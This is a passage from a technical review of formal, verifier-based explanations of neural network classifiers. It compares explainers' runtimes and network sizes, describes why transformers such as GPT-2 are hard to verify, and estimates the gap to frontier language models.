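The number of ReLUs is also an imperfect measure, because a ReLU that the bounds have already fixed as active or inactive adds no cases to check. The best measure would be the number of ReLUs still undecided in the hardest solver calls. Gomes and colleagues report something close, the share of ReLUs fixed before and during the loop, but most papers give only the total.

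### One tool measured twice

The FAME and VeriX+ papers both report results for VeriX+ that should match, so comparing them gives an idea of how much numbers can differ between papers. To compare FAME with VeriX+, Boumazouza and colleagues reran VeriX+ on the networks its developers had trained, with the same ε, binary search and ranking of rival classes. Both papers started from 100 images per data set and left out those that needed no fixed pixels.

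| Network | Pixels kept, original | Pixels kept, rerun | Seconds, original | Seconds, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 180 | 280 | 28 | 14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 101 | 160 | 42 | 57 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 334 | 313 | 150 | 56 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 356 | 338 | 251 | 185 |

The rerun used an Apple laptop-class processor instead of a desktop one. A faster machine could explain the shorter times, but not why one network took longer, and it should not change the number of pixels in each AXp. If the images and the traversal order are the same and the verifier decides every call, the AXps must be the same, yet on MNIST they grew by more than half. Boumazouza and colleagues may have used different images or computed the order with different bounds, or the verifier may have left some calls undecided.

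Even with the tool, network and ε held constant, times differed by a factor of up to 2.7, so a gap of that size between different tools in different papers is not evidence that either tool is faster. Comparisons within a paper are much safer, although De Palma and colleagues assigned each combination of network and data set to one of several machines with two GPU models. Their comparisons of methods on the same network are therefore fair, but comparisons between networks are less reliable.

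### What else moves a runtime

*FAME* counts each colour pixel as one feature and frees its three colour values together, so a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 features. Counting each colour value separately would give 3,072 features and triple the number of calls in the plain deletion loop. Explanation sizes would also have a different meaning, because an explainer could fix a pixel's red value while freeing its green and blue values.

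VeriX took 115 seconds to explain a 1,458-pixel aircraft-taxiing image but 161 seconds to explain a 784-pixel handwritten digit. Each network had 20 ReLUs. The taxiing network outputs a single number, so VeriX had no rival classes to rule out for that image.

In Huang and Marques-Silva's aircraft-collision experiments, doubling the allowed change, ε, made the median run 18 times as long. But a larger ε need not mean much longer runs if the network also changes. On traffic signs, FaVeX took 26 seconds for a network with 20 ReLUs at ε = 0.05 and 30 seconds for one with 100 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The larger network's explanations were also shorter, at 287 pixels against 352. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the larger network is more robust.

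**Training and choice of images.** Wu and colleagues trained their fully connected MNIST network a second time, adding images altered to fool it. The table shows the effect on correctly classified images at ε = 0.05. The last column is calculated from the other two and counts an image that needs no fixed pixels as zero.

| Training | Images that need no fixed pixels | Average AXp without those images | Average AXp with them |
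|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 177 pixels | 170 pixels |
| Adversarial | 52.3% | 128 pixels | 61 pixels |

Adversarial training shortens the explanations by 28% if the average leaves out the robust images and by 64% if it includes them. Robust images also take almost no time with binary search. VeriX+ leaves these images out, while FaVeX averages over the first 100 test images. For the ordinary network, explanations of wrongly classified images averaged 399 pixels, more than twice the average for correctly classified images, so a sample with many errors will probably take longer.

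**Timeouts.** The median aircraft-collision run at ε = 0.05 took 27 seconds, but a single call reaching the 4,800-second limit would have made it almost 180 times as long. On large networks, reported runtimes depend partly on the time limit the experimenters chose. FaVeX, with a limit of 60 seconds per call, left 249 pixels undecided on its largest MNIST network. Raising the limit to 300 seconds, as in VeriX, could add up to 17 hours per image for those pixels alone, perhaps without deciding any of them. Papers also differ in how they count timeouts. Kolárik and colleagues counted each one as twice the limit, whereas Izza and Marques-Silva left unfinished images out of their averages.

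All this makes it risky to infer a scaling trend from published runtimes, even those from a single paper. FaVeX took 21, 48, 613 and 4,447 seconds on average for MNIST networks that range from 20 to roughly 230,000 ReLUs. The largest network had some ten thousand times as many ReLUs as the smallest and took about 210 times as long, but ε also rose from 0.1 to 0.25, the two larger networks had special training, and the averages cover 100, 100, ten and three images. Above all, the explanations changed from nearly always minimal to ones with dozens or hundreds of undecided pixels.

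### Growth under each guarantee

**Smallest AXps** have been computed only for inputs with little more than a few dozen features, or about 100 words of text with bounded changes. The 3,680 neurons in the table belong to an additive model, where most calls cover only a small part of the network. None of the studies here reports a smallest AXp for an unrestricted network on images.

**Subset-minimal AXps over full input ranges** have been computed for networks with 20 ReLUs in 2018 and 48 in 2026, on images of 784 pixels. The later networks separate ten digits instead of two, but an explanation takes more than twice as long. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) still uses the 2018 procedure and MILP encoding, adding only one binary variable for each rival class.

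**Subset-minimal AXps with bounded changes** reached image networks with 60 ReLUs in 2022 and 100 in 2025. For networks with only five inputs, they reached 300 ReLUs in 2023. If we ignore the change in definition and count from the 20 ReLUs reached in 2018, the size of the image networks explained has doubled about every three years.

**Sound explanations without proven minimality** have been computed for much larger networks, with 106,416 ReLUs in 2022 and about 230,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than 10,000 times the 2018 one, but nearly all of that growth came in one step, when VeriX replaced its complete verifier with DeepPoly. Over the next three years the record roughly doubled, which isn't much faster than the growth from 60 to 100 ReLUs for minimal explanations in the same period. The quality of the results improved more than the size, since FaVeX can also show that hundreds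 of the fixed pixels matter.

If the verifier used by Izza and colleagues answered every call on their largest network, then they computed minimal explanations for a network of about 95,000 neurons in 2024, and the 100 ReLUs of FaVeX are not a record. This is doubtful, because the standard loop failed on networks of comparable size in the FaVeX tests. But those tests used different networks and values of ε, so only a count of the verifier's undecided calls could settle this.

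### Where the gains came from

Accepting a weaker guarantee did the most to increase the size of the networks explained. VeriX ran the same loop with a complete verifier and with DeepPoly, which is incomplete. DeepPoly made little difference on small networks. It cut the average time from 175 to 106 seconds on MNIST, but both versions took just over 14 minutes on traffic signs. Large networks could be explained only with DeepPoly. A DeepPoly call took an average of 2.3 seconds on the network with 50,960 ReLUs and 8.5 seconds on the one with 106,416. The first figure is slightly less than the average for a call to the complete verifier on the convolutional taxiing network, which has only 20 ReLUs.

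Better search accounts for much of the speed on small networks. The evidence for this is good because De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with the plain loop using the same verifier and hardware. FaVeX was between five and 34 times as fast, but the largest network with minimal explanations was only modestly larger than before.

A small ε is probably indispensable for large networks, because wide ranges leave so many ReLUs open. But we can't quantify its contribution, because none of the studies in the table repeated a large run at several values of ε up to the full range.

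The data on GPUs are weaker still, because they don't include a run of one explainer on the same network with and without a GPU. Boumazouza and colleagues call GPU acceleration indispensable for scaling, citing benchmarks of verifiers. Yet VeriX explained a network with 106,416 ReLUs on ordinary processors four years earlier, although with looser results. The closest match is the plain loop on MNIST networks with 20 ReLUs, which took 183 seconds in the FaVeX tests with a GPU and 92 seconds in the VeriX+ tests without one. These times don't isolate the GPU's effect, because the FaVeX tests also used an ε twice as large and a MILP solver for the hard calls.

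The effect of certified training is also unknown, because there are no ordinarily trained copies of FaVeX's two convolutional networks for comparison. De Palma and colleagues name the interaction between training and explainability as a subject for future work.

### A survey and a tool's authors on the same progress

In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva writes that recent papers, including his own with Huang, have significantly improved the scalability of distance-restricted explanations for complex neural networks. He adds that an explanation is now about as hard to compute as a proof of adversarial robustness, apart from the number of features, so explainers should benefit from every advance in robustness verifiers. The survey gives no network sizes or runtimes for this claim.

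De Palma and colleagues, whose tool reached the largest size in the table, sound more cautious. They write that scalability severely limits the use of verified explanations. Their own explanations still take "in the order of an hour per image" on networks trained to be easy to verify, which they call small compared with many real applications. They tested only feedforward ReLU networks that classify images, and they consider better verifiers necessary for scaling to other architectures.

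The two accounts are compatible, since one describes progress since 2019 and the other describes what remains to be done. But how well "significantly improved" fits depends on the guarantee, and it clearly fits sound explanations. For provably minimal explanations of images, methods had reached at most 60 ReLUs when the survey appeared, unless Izza and colleagues' verifier did resolve every call. The phrase "apart from the number of features" also covers a lot of computation, because an image can require a thousand robustness proofs, most of them with hundreds of pixels free at once.

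## What the underlying verifiers can handle, including transformers

An explainer that needs a thousand robustness proofs per image can't scale far beyond the networks its verifier handles quickly. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, gives the best evidence of that limit. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, so solving it takes one verifier call. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost.

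### What a verifier can solve in one call

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, won in 2025 ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. The 2026 results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

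In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), each with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Vibecheck solved 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The table lists the largest networks and those most relevant to explainers. Where a benchmark sets several time limits, the figure is their average.

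| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit (s) | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 1,200 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 1,030 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 600 | 32 of 32 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 160 of 200 |
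| Convolutional networks with certified training | – | 3,072 or more | 360 | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 186 of 186 |

The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier. The standard design has about 13.6 million ReLUs, counting one for each value that its layers produce. That is roughly 59 times as many as in the largest network that FaVeX explained. However, some of the 18 problems let only one pixel vary. In a convolutional network, one pixel affects only a small patch of the early layers, so nearly all the ReLUs there stay settled. Other problems let every pixel vary, but the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes.

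The image generators and lattice networks are also large, but they have very few inputs, so a verifier can split the input range into small boxes and check each one. This isn't feasible when the inputs are thousands of pixels.

The results on residual networks are more informative about ordinary image classifiers. They understate what verifiers can do, because the proposers removed every image that CROWN alone could prove safe. They also show how much case splitting contributes. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the CIFAR-100 problems and 139 of the TinyImageNet problems, while SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, proved none.

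The networks with certified training resemble the largest ones that FaVeX explained. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks before choosing the 60 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Between 1.3% and 14.3% of the calls for each network timed out. The benchmark deliberately includes many of these hard cases, so 38 of 60 is not a typical success rate.

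Verification problems on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, originally took from seconds to days to solve. Three tools now solve each of the 186 problems within the competition's limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. A current verifier would probably be much faster than Huang and Marques-Silva's median of 494 seconds per explanation, although the competition checks different properties.

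Verifiers did much worse on binarized networks. On three networks for traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any property within 480 seconds. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and the other nine were unresolved. Small binarized networks have compact SAT encodings, but that doesn't mean today's leading verifiers can handle large ones.

An explainer also needs the verifier's proofs to be correct, because a wrong proof can make it leave out a feature that matters, which makes the explanation false. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on a single text benchmark. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is for every solver to produce proofs that can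 be checked.

### From one call to a whole explanation

If every call in the plain deletion loop takes 60 seconds, explaining a 1,024-pixel image takes 61,440 seconds, or about 17 hours. The table gives the totals for other call times and image sizes. The last column is for the 224 × 224 photographs that VGG-16 classifies.

| Time per call | 784 pixels | 1,024 pixels | 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
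| 0.1 s | 1.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 1 s | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 14 hours |
| 10 s | 2.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 5.8 days |
| 60 s | 13 hours | 17 hours | 35 days |
| 1,200 s | 11 days | 14 days | 1.9 years |

An explainer that calls the verifier once per pixel would take almost two years to explain one VGG-16 prediction if each call took 20 minutes. Explaining a 1,024-pixel image within an hour would require calls that average no more than 3.5 seconds.

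Computing a real explanation usually takes less time, because many calls end well before the limit. FaVeX had a limit of 60 seconds per call on its largest CIFAR-10 network and took 6,533 seconds per image, about a tenth of the 17 hours. Testing pixels in batches also helps when explanations are short. But QuickXplain makes two or more calls per kept pixel, so an explanation that kept 10% of a 224 × 224 photograph would still need about 10,000 calls, or 28 hours at 10 seconds each.

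Competition results are an uncertain guide to how long an average call takes. The deletion loop starts with easy calls, but it keeps freeing pixels as long as the proofs succeed, so later calls get closer to the point where the verifier starts to fail. On its largest CIFAR-10 network, FaVeX left 266 of 1,024 pixels undecided, a higher rate than the timeout rate on any of the six networks in the competition's preliminary test. However, FaVeX used a different verifier and an ε well above the one used in training.

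Restarting the verifier for every call also adds a fixed delay. The organisers measured a start-up time of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, which would add 1.6 hours over 1,024 calls. An explainer can avoid this delay by keeping the network loaded, if the verifier allows it.

Memory also limits network size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the standard programs for linear bound propagation keep all of a network's weights and bounding coefficients on one GPU. The competition's GPUs had at most 24 GB of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the weights and coefficients over several GPUs. This makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds, because the calculation is the same.

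### Why transformers are harder

The vision transformers in the competition have about 1/1,800 as many parameters as VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the verification problems involving them. They are hard to verify mainly because of the operations they use.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each token by a list of numbers. In an attention layer, it computes three further lists for each token i, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then combines them in three steps:

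- Score: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of a query
- Weight: sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ), known as the softmax
- Output: oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but in attention both factors of qᵢ · kⱼ and of sᵢⱼ vⱼ change with the input. Suppose a query is 1 + t and a key is 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two factors as independent, each between 0.5 and 1.5, and so place the product between 0.25 and 2.25, a range eight times as wide as the true one.

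Case splitting helps less here than with ReLUs, which are exactly linear in each case. The product 1 − t² is curved everywhere, so splitting the range of t at zero only narrows the interval bound to between 0.5 and 1.5. More splits reduce the error further but never remove it. Transformers also commonly replace ReLU with smooth activation functions such as GELU, for which splitting has the same limitation.

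Softmax makes the attention weights for one token sum to 1, a constraint that a verifier easily loses when it bounds each weight separately. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.45, and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two weights to both be 0.45, so the first token might not receive the most attention. But the third weight is at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the other two. Since the first weight is at least 0.45, the second can't exceed 0.35, and the first is always the largest.

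Finally, most transformers normalise the numbers representing each token by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Division magnifies uncertainty when the divisor can be small. If the numerator lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the result can be anything from 0.9 to 11.

The competition's vision transformers avoid part of this problem. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a version that divides by a constant after training. The networks classify 60% to 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and each pixel value may change by up to 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 images. However, the proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so wrong proofs would be hard to detect on this benchmark, and ACT gave ten wrong answers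 elsewhere in the main track. The 123 images that α,β-CROWN solved are a safer measure of the state of the art.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) improves one step of verification by computing exact bounds on softmax attention when each score has a known range. Its tests on real images use small classifiers that divide a handwritten digit into 16 or 49 patches.

### Verifying GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger transformers, using versions of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. It allows every number in every token's representation to change by at most ε, and verifies either the model's output or which token receives the most attention.

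Their method stores quantities as polynomials in shared variables, so products keep their dependence on the input. In the example above, it would store 1 − t² and obtain the exact range. It also builds in the rule that attention weights sum to 1.

The table shows the main results. "Attack limit" is the share of cases in which attacks found no counterexample, so no correct method could certify more than that.

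| Model | Property | ε | Certified | Attack limit | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | positive or negative sentence | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | most attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70% | 73% | 5 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | most attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 48% | 78% | 22 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | most attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% | 2,700 |
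| GPT-2, 124 million | next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 |

Linear bound propagation almost completely fails on the second layer of GPT-2, where CROWN certified 0.2% of the cases and plain interval bounds certified 26.9%.

The next-token result covers 45 of 50 inputs, but it compares the predicted token with only the 19 other most likely tokens. Including all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens reduces the figure to 20 of 50.

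Only the first-layer results are strict proofs. For anything deeper, Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear function and add an allowance for the error, which they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2's output). A strict formula for the error exists, but on a small four-layer transformer it gave a bound at least 75 times the sampled estimate, and on GPT-2 the bound would probably be too large to prove much. Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and ε found no counterexample. That is good evidence, but it can't replace a proof, because verifiers are meant to rule out the counterexamples that attacks miss.

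The input range is also tiny. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word. The second-layer tests used inputs of only eight tokens.

Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters. They report that a related 2025 method could not handle models of BERT's size. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method from the NeuralSAT team for verifying large GPT models.

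### Explaining latent features and circuits

An AXp lists input features. Researchers have also tried to give formal explanations in terms of what a network computes internally, which can avoid much of the difficulty but gives a narrower guarantee.

Prototype-based networks are the clearest example. They turn an image into a list of internal (latent) features, then choose the class from the distances between these features and learned prototypes, such as the typical head of a bird species. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of latent features that implies a condition on the latent representation. Every input that meets the condition gets the same class, and minimality is defined as for an AXp.

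The geometry of distances can replace the verifier. Suppose a network picks the class of the nearest prototype, two prototypes A and B are 5 units apart, and an image's latent representation is 1 unit from A. By the triangle inequality, the representation is at least 4 units from B, so the distance to A alone guarantees A's class. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends such explanations to other types of prototype network and notes that computing them requires no external solver.

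The proof starts from the latent features, so it doesn't involve the part of the network that computes them from pixels, and that part can be any size without making the proof harder. But the explanation doesn't show which pixels produced the features, and a reader has to trust some other method for that. A latent explanation of a large network is therefore no evidence that an explainer could find an AXp of its pixels.

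Circuit discovery looks for a part of a network, called a circuit, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Most methods test a circuit on examples, and a small change to the input can break the match between the circuit and the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces an algorithm that uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs. This resembles searching for an AXp, but over parts of the network instead of input features. Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that the algorithm applies to vision models.

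Researchers often interpret a language model through a stand-in network whose features are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, rebuilds the numbers inside one layer from a few active features. Ladner and Althoff check such stand-ins formally. They connect the stand-in and the original model side by side and use a verifier to bound the largest difference between their outputs. The allowed inputs are meant to include versions of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms.

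For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified difference was typically below 1 for every number in the layer. Replacing words changes those numbers by about as much, so the match isn't close. The match gets worse in later layers, where attacks also found larger differences, so loose bounds can't be the only cause. Training an autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier in mind reduced the verified difference by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 for all allowed inputs.

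Ladner and Althoff also verified stand-ins for single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, each in a separate proof. For layers after the first, they took the input ranges from sample sentences because verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. The proofs therefore don't show that every allowed sentence stays within those ranges. Zhang and colleagues followed a range of inputs through all of GPT-2, but relied on a sampled error estimate. Neither paper gives a strict proof for a whole model.

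### What an AXp of a language model would need

Among the explainers covered here, only VeriX+ has computed AXp-style explanations for transformers, including one that classifies film reviews. None has been applied to GPT-2 or any other model that generates text.

If each token counts as one feature, a short text would need a manageable number of calls. At the 18 seconds that Zhang and colleagues needed per input, eight calls would take less than two and a half minutes. But the result would usually be uninformative. In 45 of their 50 tests, the prediction held against the 19 most likely alternatives while all tokens varied at once. If the sampled error estimate is right, no token has to stay fixed in those cases, so the AXp for that comparison is empty.

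To be informative, an explanation would have to allow real changes of wording. Some words would still have to stay fixed, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of Ladner and Althoff's tests. Zhang and colleagues verified attention over ranges that include whole paraphrases, but only in the first layer of BERT-tiny.

Ladner and Althoff suggest verifying a language model one block at a time. For each block, the verifier would assume a range of inputs and prove that the outputs always fall within the range assumed for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the ranges they used were still about five times too small. Widening the ranges makes each proof harder, so they also propose retraining parts of the model to make its outputs vary less.

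## The distance to frontier models and whether it is shrinking

Strict proofs about GPT-2, a model from 2019, cover only its first layer. Formal explainers have handled only networks far smaller than GPT-2, and current frontier models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2.

### How large frontier models are

Developers usually publish the size of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and count them. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each task, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026).

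The companies behind the leading closed models don't disclose their models' sizes, so outsiders can only estimate them. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) inferred from speed and price that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall, which gives 720 billion for GPT-4o and 9.7 trillion for the newer GPT-5.5. The two estimates for GPT-4o differ by a factor of 3.6, so neither method is precise enough to give a ratio between the size of frontier models and the size of the networks these explainers can handle.

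Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral Large 4 scored 41%, so Kimi is the better stand-in.

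### The gap in parameters

The table divides the size of each open model by the size of three networks from the comparison of explainers.

| Explained network | Guarantee | Parameters | Ratio to Mistral Large 4 | Ratio to Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX, 230,000 ReLUs | bounded changes, minimality unproven | 17.2 million | 58,000 | 163,000 |
| FaVeX, 100 ReLUs | bounded changes, nearly always minimal | 157,000 | 6.4 million | 18 million |
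| Gomes and colleagues, 48 ReLUs | full input range, minimal | 6,700 | 149 million | 418 million |

Counting only active parameters would make the ratios 19 times smaller for Mistral's model and 27 times smaller for Kimi. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A verifier can ignore the other experts only if no allowed input activates them. For example, a router might pick the expert with the higher of two scores. If the first score always lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the second expert never runs, and the verifier can drop it like a ReLU that is always off. If the ranges overlap, the proof has to cover both experts. The active count is therefore a fair measure for very small input changes, but replacing whole words could activate many more experts.

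Parameter counts also don't reflect text length, although longer texts produce more activations. The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters regardless of how long the text is. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 activations per token, not counting attention, for a total of 36,864. A text of eight tokens therefore produces about 295,000 activations, somewhat more than the 230,000 ReLUs of the largest FaVeX network, and a text of 1,000 tokens produces 37 million.

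### Longer inputs and generated text

The large FaVeX networks take a 1,024-pixel image and return one of ten labels. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, and Mistral gives the same limit for Large 4. If each pixel and each token counts as one feature, a full input to either model has about 1,000 times as many features as the image.

FaVeX took an average of 6.4 seconds per pixel on its largest network. At that rate, a million features would take 74 days, assuming a call on a frontier model takes no longer than one on a small image classifier.

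An ideal verifier would need no more computation per call than running the model once. Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With such a verifier, the deletion loop for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a million-token prompt would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per call and 2 × 10²³ for a million calls, one per token. That is about two thirds of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the total is a million times smaller, because the number of calls and the length of each both shrink by a factor of 1,000. For ordinary prompts, then, the obstacle is proving anything about such a model in a single call, rather than the number of calls.

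Generated text complicates the definition of an AXp, which guarantees that the output stays the same. A language model's output is a long series of tokens, each chosen from tens of thousands. The definition still works if the model always picks the likeliest token. The whole answer then stays the same exactly when each token remains the likeliest one given the prompt and the original answer up to that point. The explainer can therefore check each position separately, but a 500-token answer would need up to 500 proofs for every feature the explainer frees.

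However, chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens, so there is often no single answer to preserve. Most readers would also want to know whether the meaning stays the same, which it can even when every sentence changes. Someone would first have to define which answers count as equal in a form that a verifier can check, a step that image classifiers don't need because their labels can be compared directly.

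### How fast the frontier has moved

Language models grew extremely fast around the time of the first formal explanations of neural networks. Erdil traces the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later, and to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 in March 2023. The trend then reversed, and by late 2024 the leading models were probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size. Demand had grown so much that the cost of running a model mattered more, so developers trained smaller models on more data or on the outputs of larger ones.

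The growth rate depends heavily on which models one counts. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, fitted a single trend to 129 notable systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that size doubled every four months, but they found no growth among the 27 systems above 70 billion parameters. According to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, the analyst firm Omdia estimates that frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years.

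Open models are getting larger again. The largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. Erdil had given an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

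The next table shows the ratio of a leading language model's size to that of the largest explained network with a known parameter count at the time. GPT-2 refers to its largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Year | Language model | Ratio, minimal AXps | Ratio, sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 73 million | 5.8 million |
| 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 million | 163,000 |

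The gap to frontier models has narrowed since 2023 but is still wider than in 2019. For minimal AXps, it is almost 190 times as wide as in 2019, even though the 2019 explainers let the free features vary over their full range and the 2026 explainers don't.

The narrowing for sound explanations since 2023 is also less impressive than a factor of 35 suggests. The 2023 figure uses a VeriX network with 312,000 parameters, because the size of VeriX's larger traffic-sign network is unknown. Counted in ReLUs, which we saw earlier are the better measure of difficulty, the record only doubled between 2022 and 2025.

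### Extending the trends

If the explainers' record grows by a factor g each year and frontier models grow by a factor h, a gap of size R closes after

log R / log(g/h) years

as long as g is larger than h. Sound explanations went from about 15,700 parameters in 2018 to 17.2 million in 2025, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. With frontier models frozen at 2.8 trillion parameters, the formula gives log 163,000 / log 2.7, or about 12 years. The table starts from 2025 and applies each growth rate to the gap in parameters, including the rates measured in ReLUs.

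| Trend | Yearly growth | Gap closes if the frontier stands still | Gap closes if it grows by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, parameters, 2018–2025 | 2.7-fold | 2037 | 2038 |
| Sound, ReLUs, 2022–2025 | 29% | 2072 | 2083 |
| Minimal, parameters, 2018–2025 | 39% | 2076 | 2085 |
| Minimal, ReLUs, 2018–2025 | 26% | 2098 | 2117 |

The size of frontier models grew by an average factor of 2.9 a year from GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If they kept up that pace, none of these trends would catch up.

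These dates span 80 years, which is a good reason not to treat any of them as a forecast. Each growth rate comes from two or three networks, and the latest point for sound explanations is an average over three images. The earliest date also depends on weaker guarantees and on the switch to incomplete verifiers, which explainers can make only once. Meanwhile, the time per explanation rose from 53 seconds to almost two hours.

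Extrapolating along a smooth curve is also mathematically doubtful, because it assumes that doubling a network's size makes the problem harder by some fixed factor. In the worst case, doubling the number of ReLUs that bounds leave undecided squares the number of cases. Bounds have so far determined whether many of the ReLUs in trained networks are active or inactive, but no theorem guarantees that this will continue at a larger scale.

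The trends describe feedforward image classifiers with ReLUs. Frontier models are transformers, and current verifiers struggle even with transformers of about 70,000 parameters. Progress on ReLU networks might carry over only partly to attention layers.

### Why the gap could close

Verifiers can handle much larger networks than explainers can. α,β-CROWN has solved single problems on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. An explainer that could routinely make verifier calls at that scale would cut the parameter ratio to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 163,000 to about 20,000. Bassan and colleagues, who speed up explanations by merging similar neurons, describe verification as advancing rapidly and expect their method to scale with it, because merging works with any verifier that can handle the smaller network.

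Explainers have also made little use of modern hardware. *FAME* notes that earlier methods relied heavily on exact solvers that run only on CPUs. FAME's linear bounds need only one backward pass through the network. The computation this takes is proportional to the number of layers times the number of neurons, and a GPU can do much of it in parallel. If the bounds stayed tight on large models, this approach would be feasible even at frontier scale.

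Attacks can help where bounds fail, as FaVeX's confirmed pixels show. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that counterexamples usually get easier to find as the allowed changes grow.

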